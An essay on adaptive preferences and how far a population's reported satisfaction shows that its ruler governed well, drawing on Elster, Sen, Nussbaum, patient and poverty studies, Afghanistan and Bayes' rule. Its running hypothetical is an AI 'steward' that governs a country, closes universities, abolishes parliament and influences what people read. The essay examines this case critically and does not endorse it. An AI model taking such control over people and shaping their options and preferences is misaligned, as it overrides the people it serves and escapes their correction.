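# Adaptive preferences and satisfaction reports as evidence about a ruler's conduct

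## What a contented population can and cannot show about its ruler

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because other options were, or seemed, out of reach. Philosophers and economists have debated such preferences under that name since the early 1980s, mostly in work on poverty, the position of women and utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best policy is the one that produces the most total welfare. Adaptive preferences also matter for judging a ruler, meaning any person, government or system with great power over a population. If people can grow content with bad conditions, the contentment that rulers like to point to is weaker evidence of good government than it looks, and weaker still where the ruler can influence what people know and want.

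An AI steward is an AI system that governs a society, or runs most of what governs it, on people's behalf. Suppose one has governed a country for twenty years, setting the budget, running the schools and strongly influencing what people read. In a survey, most people say they are satisfied with their lives. Everyone answers sincerely, so each answer is a satisfaction report, meaning a sincere answer to a question about how satisfied someone is with life or with the ruler. The steward's defenders take the result as proof that it has governed well.

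The argument from a population's satisfaction to its ruler's good conduct has two steps. The first is that people are satisfied, so they are flourishing, meaning that their lives are going well for them, whatever the right account of that turns out to be. The second is that because they are flourishing, the ruler must have governed well. Either step can fail even if the other holds.

Suppose the steward closed the universities in its third year because graduates asked awkward questions. People who were eighteen at the time minded strongly. Now thirty-five, they have found other work and rarely think about it. Their children have never met a university student. All of them may sincerely report that they are satisfied, but on many views of a good life they have all lost something important, so their satisfaction does not show that they are flourishing.

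Suppose instead that people really are flourishing, but because of a gas field discovered the year before the steward took office. The revenue pays for good hospitals and a short working week, but the steward wastes a third of it. Most rulers would have done better with the same money, so the flourishing doesn't show that the steward governed well, even though every satisfied citizen is right about her own life. Most people could also report being satisfied if the steward had confiscated the land of a minority, such as one family in twenty.

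### Changed desires, changed standards and insincere answers

A high satisfaction score can have several causes. Consider a woman who hoped, before the steward's time, to sit in parliament. There is no parliament now, and she says she is satisfied. Her desires may have changed, so that she no longer wants a political career and would turn one down. Her standards may have changed, so that she would still take the seat and still ranks a life with it above the one she has, but now counts as satisfactory a life she would once have called a disappointment. Or she may be insincere because she worries about who will read the form. Insincerity is a serious problem for surveys under powerful rulers, but it is separate from adaptation, which would remain a problem even if every answer were honest. Adapted contentment is satisfaction that rests on adaptive preferences or lowered standards.

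Changed desires are easy to confuse with changed standards, but we can distinguish them using some simple algebra from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Sen (1985) devised it for a different purpose in *The Standard of Living*, to show that people's satisfaction from goods and their ranking of those goods can move in opposite directions. He imagined a person who ranks all bundles of goods the same way in two periods but gets less satisfaction from each bundle in the later period. She can move to a bundle she ranks higher and end up less satisfied.

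The steward's case turns this round. Let G be the better life and B the worse one by the woman's own ranking. Let U₀ be the satisfaction she gets from a life when the steward takes over, and U₂₀ the satisfaction she gets from it twenty years later. Suppose that

U₂₀(G) > U₂₀(B) > U₀(G) > U₀(B).

She has gone from G to B, and her satisfaction has risen from U₀(G) to U₂₀(B). If only her standards have changed, she would choose G over B at both dates. If her desires have changed, she now ranks B above G, so U₂₀(B) > U₂₀(G), and she would refuse G. An interviewer who offered her the choice would therefore detect the lowered standard but miss the altered desire, and could detect neither from the survey question alone.

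### Elster's fox

The standard example of a changed desire is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and declares them sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, based an essay on the fable for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), in which he criticized utilitarians for taking people's wants as given. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants must say that keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them because he could not have them. Elster asks why wants should determine what a society chooses if they were shaped by a process that had already settled the choice. The same utilitarian reasoning would conclude that closing the universities in the steward's country did no harm, because nobody there wants to study.

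The fable fits the idea a little awkwardly. In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Richard Holton remarks that the grapes are not sour, so the fox is mistaken, whereas a fox who stopped wanting grapes would not be. Elster uses "adaptive preference" only for a change in how someone values an option, and treats a change in how someone perceives it as wishful thinking. An employee who misses a promotion may decide that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job is not worth having, which is an adaptive preference.

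Elster defines adaptive preferences by how they form. Wanting many things one cannot get creates tension, and a psychological drive relieves it by adjusting the wants to what is possible, without the person intending or noticing it. Elster distinguishes this from several related processes. Preferences learned from experience tend to last, so someone who has discovered the merits of city life still prefers it after moving back to the country, while someone who merely got used to the city switches back. People who deliberately restrict their own options, as some do by marrying, already have the preference before they impose the restriction. In manipulation, someone else shapes the person's preferences. In character planning, which Stoics and Buddhists practise, people deliberately shape their own desires to fit what is possible.

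Elster thinks people who want little usually do so because it brings them relief, not because their ruler arranged it, even though the ruler benefits. The steward could end up with a contented population without propaganda, by closing off some options and waiting. So proof that the steward never tampered with anyone's mind would not restore the survey's value as evidence.

Asking people directly about their ruler, instead of about their lives, has the same problem. Elster draws on the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in the ancient world, where subjects came to glorify their rulers. The glorification followed their submission and did not cause it. If that can happen, approval of a ruler may result from living under one.

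Elster's longest example shows that satisfaction can also mislead by falling when things improve. He asks whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. With their pre-industrial wants, people are best satisfied in pre-industrial society. Industrialisation then gives them new wants, by which industrial society is better than what came before, and a still more prosperous industrial society would be better again. Elster also assumes that total satisfaction before industrialisation, measured with the old wants, was greater than total satisfaction after it, measured with the new ones. People in the industrial society would therefore hate to go back, even though they are less satisfied than their grandparents were.

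A utilitarian who uses only rankings cannot decide this case, because the old ranking favours x and the new one favours y. A utilitarian who adds up amounts of satisfaction has to prefer x. Elster finds that unacceptable because he thinks some gains in autonomy, in having wants that are one's own, must outweigh some losses of satisfaction. He thinks nobody would want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and that people who adapt their wants to their lot are in effect tranquillising themselves.

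The example depends on where the frustration came from, and Elster admits that he cannot prove this. People in industrial Britain may have come to want more, or they may have come to expect more than was likely, in which case a utilitarian can dismiss their disappointment as the result of a mistaken belief. The same doubt applies to the study that prompted Elster's argument, which found that American soldiers were more frustrated over promotion in the services where promotion was more common. This gap in the argument matters less for judging rulers than it does for utilitarianism. Whether people's wants or their hopes had risen, a steward that reopened the universities and brought back elections might well see its satisfaction figures drop, and a steward that did neither might not.

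### Sen's muted deprivation and Nussbaum's brick carrier

Sen came to the problem through the study of poverty. In the 1985 lectures he describes a man who is satisfied with his lot because of religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure, even though he is poor, exploited, overworked and ill. Sen grants that the man's happiness has some value, but denies that it can be all that matters in judging how well he lives.

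Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explains how such contentment arises. People who have gone without for a long time may be used to inequality, may not know that society could be otherwise, or may have given up hope. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems feasible, because this spares them constant disappointment. They remain as hungry and overworked as before, but their deprivation is, in Sen's phrase, "muted in the metric of happiness or desire fulfilment". Sen adds that very unequal arrangements often last because the people at the bottom come to think them legitimate, so it can be a serious error to read an absence of protest as an absence of inequality. A lack of protest in the steward's country would therefore be open to the same doubt as the survey. In their introduction to the 1982 collection, Sen and Williams go further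 and suggest that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage even to desire freedom, in which case that person's reports of contentment would be honest.

In her chapter *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum recounts a survey conducted near Calcutta a year after the Bengal famine of 1943. Researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people about their health, including many widows and widowers. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Among widows the figure was 2.5 per cent, and none chose "indifferent", although widows were generally worse off in health and nutrition. The widows probably still wanted to be well but had a different idea of how bad a person's health must be before she may call it bad. That would make this a case of different standards rather than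 different desires, though the percentages alone cannot settle the question.

Nussbaum's best-known case, from *Women and Human Development* (2000), is Jayamma, a woman in her middle sixties from Trivandrum in southern India. For about forty-five years, Jayamma worked eight hours a day carrying bricks to a kiln. She carried 500 to 700 bricks a day, stacked twenty at a time on a plank on her head, and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men who started with the same work later moved on to moulding bricks and loading the kiln, which was lighter and paid up to twice as much. Women were never considered for those jobs or allowed to learn the skills. Jayamma's husband spent most of his earnings on tobacco, drink and meals for himself, so her wage supported the children. Nussbaum reports that she never complained or protested. A utilitarian who took her acceptance at face value would have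 no reason to change anything.

Nussbaum's two accounts of Jayamma do not quite agree. In the portrait at the start of the book, Jayamma feels that she has a bad deal but sees no way of changing it. In the later chapter, she does not think the division of labour at the kiln is bad at all. A woman who resents her treatment but has stopped fighting it might well report low satisfaction, and a survey would then detect her discontent. A woman who sees nothing wrong would report high satisfaction. An observer would see either woman go to work and say nothing. Jayamma also refuses to work as a domestic servant because she thinks servants ally themselves with a class that is their enemy, which suggests that she still makes political judgements. The case supports Nussbaum's warning against taking silence as evidence that someone is flourishing, but it also supports a warning she does not draw from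 it, against assuming that someone who is silent has adapted to her circumstances.

Another of Nussbaum's cases is more clearly relevant to judging a ruler. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she spoke with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their conditions and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they washed more, kept flies off their food, and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent had risen sharply, so satisfaction surveys taken before and after would probably have made the programme look harmful, though it was one of the better things any government had done for them. Elster's reasoning about industrial Britain would lead one to expect much the same. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most,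 the women answered at once that they were cleaner now, and she adds that they would not choose to go back.

### Two different complaints about adapted contentment

Elster, Sen and Nussbaum are often cited together, but they find different faults in contented people's preferences. Elster objects to how a preference arose, while Sen and Nussbaum object to the deprivation it hides. Their definitions differ accordingly. For Elster, a preference is adaptive if a blind drive brought it into line with what was available. In the 1985 and 1987 texts, Sen describes adaptive preferences more than he defines them, saying that deprived people's desires shrink to what they think they can get. Nussbaum speaks of people who adjust their desires to the way of life they know. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of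 the concept, despite its importance to her work.

Elster and Nussbaum disagree about which adapted preferences are suspect. Nussbaum recalls wanting, as a child, to be the best opera singer in the world. Other children want to be basketball stars but turn out short. Most of them drop the ambition without ever deciding to, because they see that it is hopeless, just as the fox stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. This change is suspect on Elster's definition, but Nussbaum thinks it is usually a good thing. She argues that the medieval peasant who never aspired to political equality is a different case, because people have a right to equality. Drawing that distinction requires a theory of justice and of central human goods, and hers takes the form of a list of capabilities, the things a person is really able to do or be. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), a critical discussion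 of Elster, raises a different objection, that fitting one's desires to what is possible can be perfectly rational and autonomous.

Elster's definition also leaves out people who never wanted what they lack. The fox once wanted the grapes, but many of the women Sen and Nussbaum have in mind never wanted schooling or a fair wage, because they grew up never thinking that such things were for them. Nussbaum considers this lifelong habituation the more important case for women.

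After twenty years, the steward's country could include a man of fifty who once hoped to emigrate, found the border closed, and lost interest, and a woman of twenty-two who has never thought of leaving. Elster would want to know the history of the man's preference, and might find nothing in the woman's case that fits his description of an adaptive preference. Sen and Nussbaum would ask what each of them lacks now, and whether it matters. If the steward had good reason to close the border, such as a plague abroad, Sen and Nussbaum might not object to either person's contentment, while Elster would still hesitate over the man's. To judge whether the survey is trustworthy, we therefore have to know both how the contentment came about and what the contented people lack.

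### Why real well-being would still not settle the matter

How much these problems weaken the inference from satisfaction to flourishing depends on what flourishing is. On the pleasure account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. On the desire account, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On the objective-goods account, certain things, such as health, knowledge and freedom, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

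On the pleasure and desire accounts, Jayamma's life at the kiln went well to the extent that she felt fine or had what she wanted, even if she had adapted to her circumstances. Sen argues against both accounts. He points out that being happy is not a way of judging anything, and that a person can sensibly say she still values what she lacks but has learnt to be happy without it. Desire is more closely tied to valuing, because people tend to desire what they value. But they desire things because they value them, and "I value it because I desire it" would be a strange reply to someone who asked what was good about a thing.

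Defenders of the pleasure account can reply to Sen that the contented poor man really is doing well, and that what offends us is the injustice of how others treat him. Ignoring what people want would also be a mistake. Even Nussbaum rejects the view that desires are irrelevant to what is good, because it disregards what people have learnt from living their own lives. The steward's survey has some value on any of the three accounts. If the answers are sincere, most people in the country do not feel wretched, which is good in itself.

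If adapted contentment is real well-being, as its defenders claim, then a satisfied population is flourishing. What this shows about the ruler's conduct is still an open question. A man who lost a leg through a surgeon's carelessness may be truly happy ten years later, but no hospital would accept his happiness as evidence that the operation went well.

In his preface to Elster's book, Holton says that if people's preferences adapt without limit, then whatever anyone does will satisfy them. He means this as an objection to utilitarianism as a guide to action, because a government cannot use a test that every policy passes to choose between policies. The objection applies equally to using satisfaction to judge a ruler afterwards. If preferences adapted without limit, a careful ruler and a negligent one would both govern a satisfied country after twenty years, so a satisfaction survey could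 not help anyone find out which kind of ruler they had.

A survey in the twentieth year measures happiness only in that year, so equal results would not show that the two stewards governed equally well, even on the pleasure account. People take time to adapt. Those who were eighteen when the universities closed may have had several bitter years, and a utilitarian who adds up happiness must count those years.

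Satisfaction surveys also leave out the dead. Sen calculated in 1987 that India would have had about 30 million more women alive if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's, and he linked the gap to inequalities between the sexes in food and medical care. Even an honest survey could not have included these women. If a ruler's neglect kills the people it harms most, a survey can reach only the survivors.

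Unlimited adaptation is an extreme assumption, since probably nobody adapts to everything. If there are hardships that people never get used to, then widespread reported satisfaction after twenty years is good evidence that the steward has not inflicted those hardships on most of the population. It is hardly evidence about the hardships that people do get used to.

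## How far people's satisfaction adapts to bad conditions

People get used to some hardships much more than others. Researchers have studied this by following patients after surgery, Germans after they became poor, and whole populations through years of war or unrest. Some asked people how satisfied they were with their lives. Others used the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best possible).

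### Why a recovered score is hard to interpret

Suppose a citizen rated her life 7 out of 10 before the steward closed the universities, 5 a year later, and 7 again ten years after that. She may have lost the desire to study, just as the woman who once hoped to sit in parliament lost that hope. But her score could also have recovered while she still wanted to study. She may have stopped feeling bad about the closure, as people get over many disappointments without changing their minds about what they lost. Or she may feel as bad as she did just after the closure but now use the scale differently, giving a 7 to the sort of life she once rated a 5.

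Many researchers use panel studies, in which they interview the same people repeatedly and compare each person's answers only with her own earlier ones. This accounts for people who never give a score above 6, but not for people who change how they use the scale between interviews. Researchers can correct for such changes, but the main studies of adaptation use uncorrected answers.

Evidence that people adapt to bad conditions is weaker than evidence that they don't. When a person's satisfaction score recovers, her life may feel better to her, or she may only have become a more lenient judge of it. Leniency can't explain a score that stays low for years, and if she has become more lenient, her life must feel even worse than her score suggests.

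### Patients who knew their condition was permanent

Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, tested the prediction that a hardship is harder to bear if it will end. They studied patients who had just had a colostomy or ileostomy, in which a surgeon diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen and waste collects in a bag outside the body. Surgeons can later reverse some of these operations but not others, mostly for anatomical reasons, so patients with very different prospects live with much the same disability in the meantime.

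The researchers recruited patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and sent them questionnaires one week, one month and six months after they went home. Of the 71 who returned the first questionnaire and knew whether their operation was reversible, 41 said it was and 30 said it was permanent. The two groups' average scores moved in opposite directions.

| Patients and measure | One week | Six months |
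|---|---|---|
| Permanent: life satisfaction (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Reversible: life satisfaction (1–7) | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Permanent: ladder (0–10) | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Reversible: ladder (0–10) | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Satisfaction rose significantly among patients whose condition was permanent, but its fall among those whose condition was reversible was not statistically significant. The safer reading is therefore that the permanent group adapted and the reversible group did not. The permanent group became more satisfied even though symptoms such as leaking bags bothered both groups about equally, and bothered both more over time.

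Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Admitting a loss hurts, so people may put it off for as long as they have an alternative. They may not want to spend effort adjusting to something that might soon be over. And a patient who expects to recover keeps comparing the present with a better life, which makes the present look worse.

The permanent patients probably still wanted working bowels. The researchers remark that almost nobody would choose a permanent disability over a temporary one. More likely, these patients felt better, or judged their lives by a lower standard, while still ranking their old lives above their new ones. The questionnaire could not confirm this. It included the statement "If I could live my life over, I would change nothing", but the researchers left the answers out of the score because they thought newly disabled patients might interpret it differently.

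The study is also very small. Only 33 patients, 19 with permanent operations and 14 with reversible ones, supplied usable scores both at the start and at six months. Some of the others had died or become too ill to continue. Thirteen patients had already had their operations reversed by the last questionnaire, so the researchers excluded their final scores. Some of the remaining reversible patients may have had their second operation delayed, and the delay could have made them unhappy whether or not hope did. Patients with and without follow-up scores had started out about equally satisfied, which is reassuring but does not rule out an effect of delay.

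Other research on patients is mixed. In the interviews reported in *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients*, one patient who expected a reversal within a month or two predicted that a permanent opening would be more depressing. Another, whose surgeon could not guarantee the result of a reversal, preferred to keep the opening because it had "already become part of me". In the two studies reported in *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2012), newly disabled patients expected their well-being, functioning and general health to improve significantly, but later reported little improvement. People therefore do not automatically adapt to a disability in the first months.

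### Restrictions that people expect to last

The colostomy patients lost something through illness, whereas citizens can lose something because a government takes it away. Psychologists had two conflicting theories about how people respond to such restrictions. In one, people rationalize a restriction by finding reasons to think it is not so bad. In the other, they resist it and value the lost freedom more than before, which is called reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalize restrictions that are certain and resist those that might still fail.

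In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students told the law was certain liked the lower limits more than those told nothing about a law, and students told it could still fail liked them less, though this second difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among students who drove often, both effects were clear and about equally large (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40), but students who seldom drove showed neither.

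The second experiment tested whether the students had thought a law was better when it was certain to take effect, because nobody seemed to be opposing it. The researchers told 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, set in either the United States or India. If certainty merely made the ban look sensible, it should have had the same effect in both versions, but it mattered only in the American one. Americans facing a certain ban said that using a phone while driving was less important to them, while those facing a probable ban said it was more important, so even a small chance that the ban would fail was enough to produce resistance.

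This experiment comes closer to Elster's fox than the colostomy study does, because the participants reported caring less about the lost option itself. But they reported this within minutes of reading a paragraph, so the change in attitude may have been temporary.

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for the same process outside the laboratory by comparing people's attitudes just before and just after a political change took effect. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 people in San Francisco the day before a ban on plastic water bottles began and 50 in the following week. The later respondents viewed the ban more favourably. She also surveyed 127 Ontario smokers two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios began, and 121 two days after.

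Before the ban, the smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in the places it would cover. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, those who answered again after the ban began gave lower estimates of their past smoking there, while those who answered again just before it began did not. They had apparently revised their memories in a way that made the ban seem a smaller loss. Similarly, people in the steward's country might sincerely recall having cared less about elections than they did at the time.

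Laurin's largest study followed 621 Americans from early December 2016 through the three days after Donald Trump's inauguration. After he took office, nearly twice as many became more positive about him as became more negative. The Association for Psychological Science reports that attitudes improved even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The improvement in the second group is hard to explain as learning, since a bad performance gave them no reason to think better of him.

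### Rule that seems permanent

Laurin and colleagues suggested that their experiments might help explain the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East. Citizens rationalize what a regime does while it feels permanent. Once they learn that similar regimes have fallen, theirs no longer feels permanent, and they may become angry about things they had put up with.

If this is right, satisfaction with a ruler depends partly on how removable the ruler seems. Say the steward and an elected government next door impose the same unpopular curfew. The neighbours have a reason to stay annoyed because they can vote their government out. Without that option, the steward's citizens are more likely to decide that the curfew is reasonable. A survey would then show more contentment under the steward, even though its mistakes were harder to undo. The steward's approval might also drop suddenly, with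 no change in how it governed, if people in another country removed their own steward.

Satisfaction may depend on what people notice as well as what they expect. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found in *Response to restrictive policies* that participants reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing had drawn their attention to the restriction. A ruler who influences what people read could therefore benefit just by not drawing attention to restrictions.

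Using these studies to judge how far satisfaction adapts to bad conditions requires a lot of extrapolation. The experiments and field studies mostly concerned minor restrictions, and the longest followed people for weeks. They measured attitudes to a particular law or politician, which can improve while a person's satisfaction with life stays the same. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalize every restriction that is certain to take effect. They give the example of a government announcing that the state will arrange all marriages from now on.

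### Germans who became poor

Sen worried that poor people's satisfaction would recover while they stayed poor. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014; discussion paper, published as a journal article in 2016) tests whether this happens in Germany, using a national survey in which the same people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 every year. The data cover about 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012. People counted as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median.

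People whose income was just below the poverty line were 0.138 points less satisfied than the same people were when not poor. At half the poverty line, the gap was about 0.35 points, roughly the same as the drop after separating from a spouse.

To test whether people adapt to poverty, the researchers took 8,115 cases in which the survey first recorded a person becoming poor, and compared the person's satisfaction beforehand with their satisfaction after one year of poverty, two years, and so on. The gap did not shrink with time, as it would have if people had adapted, but stayed between about 0.2 and 0.3 points. The one exception was a partial recovery among women after five years, which came from those who were sixty or older when they became poor and may have had more to do with widowhood than with adaptation.

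Clark and colleagues tested other explanations for their result that people do not adapt to poverty. The result held when they allowed for the depth of poverty, which could have hidden adaptation if people became poorer the longer they were poor. It also held when they dropped short spells of poverty, in case resilient people had adapted and then escaped, leaving only the unhappy behind. The result also did not simply reflect the familiar finding that people do not get used to unemployment. People who lost their jobs as they became poor made up under a tenth of the cases, and they recovered more than others did, probably because many of them found work again while still poor.

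This is strong evidence that Germans who fall into poverty do not fully adapt to it, and the problem with how people use the scale does not weaken that evidence. But Sen and Nussbaum were mostly concerned with people who had always been poor. To observe people becoming poor, the researchers had to exclude everyone who was already poor at the first interview, some of whom may never have known anything better. German poverty is also relative. Poor Germans live among people who are visibly better off, which may keep them dissatisfied. In a village where everyone is hungry, people have no better-off neighbours to compare themselves with.

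The gap is also small, even if it is permanent. If the steward's policies pushed one citizen in ten into the kind of poverty found in Germany, and nobody else's satisfaction changed, the national average would fall by 0.02 or 0.03 points on an eleven-point scale, too little for anyone looking at the average to notice.

### Afghanistan before and after 2021

Average life satisfaction has fallen sharply in some countries. The polling company Gallup put Afghanistan's average on the Cantril ladder at 4.2 in 2016 and 2.7 in 2018. The Taliban returned to power in August 2021, and a year later the average was 1.3, according to Gallup's *Afghans Lose Hope Under the Taliban* (2022). Gallup classes people as suffering if they rate both their present life and the life they expect in five years at 4 or lower. By that definition, 98 per cent of Afghans were suffering, up from 94 per cent in 2021. About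 a quarter put themselves on the lowest rung, zero.

Higher income protected Afghans less from suffering in 2022 than in 2021. In 2021, Gallup classified 86 per cent of the richest fifth and all of the poorest fifth as suffering. In 2022, the figure was at least 95 per cent in every income group.

Afghanistan's average score for 2023 to 2025 was 1.446, the lowest of 147 countries, according to Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report. The next lowest, Sierra Leone, averaged 3.251. Afghan women averaged 1.26. The national average was slightly higher than in the previous year's report, when it was the lowest the reports had ever contained, but such a small rise is hardly a sign of adaptation.

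These figures don't isolate the effect of Taliban rule. More than half of the fall since 2016 came before the Taliban returned, during a war, and in 2022 the United Nations estimated that about half the population was acutely hungry. For the question of adaptation, though, the cause of the fall matters less than the lack of a recovery. Someone who comes to expect less from her best possible life should place herself higher on the ladder even if nothing else changes, because the top rung now represents a life closer to her own. If many Afghans have lowered their expectations in this way, it has barely raised the average.

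Afghans' answers are also evidence against the idea that hopelessness brings contentment. In 2022 they expected to be on rung 1.0 in five years, lower than where they already stood. People elsewhere tend to be optimistic about the future, and Levi Stutzman, who led a study of the Afghan data, calls Afghanistan quite different in this respect (University of Toronto, *After 20-year war, Afghanistan reports lowest well-being in recorded history*). The colostomy patients had given up hope of a cure, but they could expect their condition to stay the same and build a life around it. It is much harder to adapt to hunger, or to a life that one expects to get worse.

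Afghans also still value what the Taliban took away. *Four years after Taliban takeover, Afghans overwhelmingly back girls' education* reported on a door-to-door survey of more than 2,000 people, of whom 92 per cent said it was important for girls to continue their schooling. In rural areas, 95 per cent of women and 87 per cent of men agreed. However, four years is a short time, and most of these adults could remember open schools, so we can't infer from their answers what a girl born in 2021 will want when she is twenty.

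### Arab countries before the 2011 uprisings

By 2010, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had ruled Tunisia for twenty-three years and Hosni Mubarak had ruled Egypt for twenty-nine. Both regimes must have looked close to permanent, yet their citizens were becoming less satisfied. National Review reports that the proportion of Tunisians whom Gallup classed as thriving, because they rated their present and future lives highly, fell from 24 per cent in 2008 to 14 per cent in 2010, although Tunisia's income per head rose by 32 per cent between 2005 and 2010. In Egypt, well-being had declined in every income group since 2005, and only the richest fifth had partly recovered, starting in 2009.

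*Correlation between the level of happiness and the Arab Spring* (2019), by researchers at HSE University in Moscow, found that happiness levels in 2010 would have forecast the uprisings much better than income per head or unemployment. It is easier to find a good predictor after the event than before it. Still, the surveys recorded discontent that the economic figures missed, and did so before any Arab regime had fallen. Seeing that regimes were not permanent may have helped revolt spread from one country to the next, as Laurin's group suggested, but it cannot have caused the earlier decline.

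The cause of the decline is less clear. *Unhappy Development*, a study of the region in 2009 and 2010, linked low life satisfaction to dissatisfaction with living standards, poor job prospects, and corruption in the form of favouritism. Dissatisfaction with living standards contributed most to the decline, but it is itself a satisfaction report and can rise either because people have less or because they have come to expect more. The World Bank notes that the declines were larger for the middle class than for the poor, which would fit Elster's story of frustrated expectations but also a shortage of good jobs for educated people. The Arab surveys are therefore good evidence that decades of unchallenged rule need not make a population content, but much weaker evidence that satisfaction follows the actual quality of government.

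### Differences between countries

People in poor and unhealthy countries are less satisfied than people elsewhere, so satisfaction does not adapt completely to every lasting condition. Helliwell and colleagues find that six factors account for more than three-quarters of the variation in national ladder scores from 2005 to 2025: income per head, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption. Holding the other factors constant, a country with twice another's income per head scores about 0.2 rungs higher on average, and ten more years of healthy life go with about 0.35 rungs. Many of the people surveyed have lived in the same conditions all their lives, so this is some of the best available evidence that lifelong deprivation lowers satisfaction. It is only a correlation, though, and poor countries differ from rich ones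 in many other ways.

The result for freedom is less useful than it looks because the survey measures freedom by people's reported satisfaction with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Someone who has adapted to having few choices may say she is satisfied and so be counted as free.

Everyday feelings follow a different pattern. The same six factors account for about 43 per cent of the variation in positive emotions, such as enjoyment and laughter on the previous day, and 35 per cent of the variation in negative ones. Income and healthy life expectancy do not significantly predict positive emotions. People in a poor country may therefore laugh about as often as people in a rich one and still place themselves much lower on the ladder. Perhaps feelings adapt to poverty while judgements do not, or perhaps they depend mostly on what happened that day. Either way, the steward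 could get a more flattering result by asking its citizens how they felt yesterday than by asking them to judge their lives.

### Which hardships wear off

Earlier panel studies, which Clark and colleagues summarise, broadly found that people adapt to many life events, including divorce and widowhood, but not to unemployment, which hurts about as much after several years as at the start. Findings about income are inconsistent. One study of the same German survey found that people adapt completely to income changes within four years, but it combined rises and falls. When Clark and colleagues looked only at falls, they found no adaptation for as long as income stayed down, even among people who were not poor.

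One possible explanation is that people adapt best to a loss that is over and worst to a hardship that keeps recurring. A widow can build a different life after her loss, whereas an unemployed or hungry person faces the same problem every day. The colostomy doesn't fit this explanation well, since a leaking bag is also a recurring hardship, so permanence probably matters too. Researchers have not tested the two explanations against each other.

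On this evidence, widespread satisfaction in the steward's country would make mass hunger or mass unemployment unlikely. It would reveal much less about the closed universities or the missing parliament. Most citizens lost those long ago, have no prospect of getting them back, and seldom have to think about them. One would expect adaptation to be strongest under roughly these conditions, but they are also where direct evidence is scarcest. The experiments on restrictions lasted minutes and the field studies weeks, while the long panel studies concern income, work and family in countries where people could vote. Nobody has followed the same people for twenty years after they lost a political freedom and nothing else. Researchers know even less about citizens like the woman of twenty-two who has never thought of leaving, because nobody could have asked her how satisfied she was before the border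 closed.

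## How strongly satisfaction counts as evidence of good rule

Adaptation weakens satisfaction as evidence of good government because it makes people likely to be satisfied under a bad ruler too. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how far new evidence should change a belief, lets us calculate by how much. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A claim that is 75 per cent likely to be true has odds of 3 to 1.

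Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, imagines a disease that one in five patients has, so the odds that a patient is sick are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of sick patients and 30 per cent of healthy ones. Out of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so the odds that a patient with a positive result is sick are 18 to 24, or 3 to 4. It is quicker to divide 90 by 30, which gives 3, and multiply the original odds by that.

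That multiplier is the likelihood ratio. In the case of a ruler, it is how probable a finding is if the ruler governs well, divided by how probable it is if the ruler governs badly:

odds of good rule after the finding = odds before × P(finding | good rule) ÷ P(finding | bad rule)

The finding counts in the ruler's favour if the ratio is above 1, counts against the ruler if it is below 1, and is no evidence either way if it is exactly 1.

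### A satisfied country under a good or bad steward

Suppose an observer thinks, before seeing the survey, that the steward is equally likely to have governed well or badly, so the odds of good rule are 1 to 1. The survey finds that most people are satisfied, a result we assume has a probability of 0.9 under a good steward. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AI steward or any other ruler.

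Suppose high satisfaction has a probability of 0.9 under a good steward. If people did not adapt to bad government, it might have a probability of 0.3 under a bad steward, because even a badly governed place can be lucky enough to have a gas field. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, and seeing high satisfaction would raise an observer's belief that the steward governs well from 50 to 75 per cent.

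If people do adapt, the probability of high satisfaction under a bad steward might be 0.8, still below the 0.9 for a good steward because adaptation is incomplete. The ratio then falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, and belief in good rule rises only to 53 per cent. An estimate of 0.8 suits a steward that closed the universities and abolished parliament, but 0.3 would be better for one that let people go hungry.

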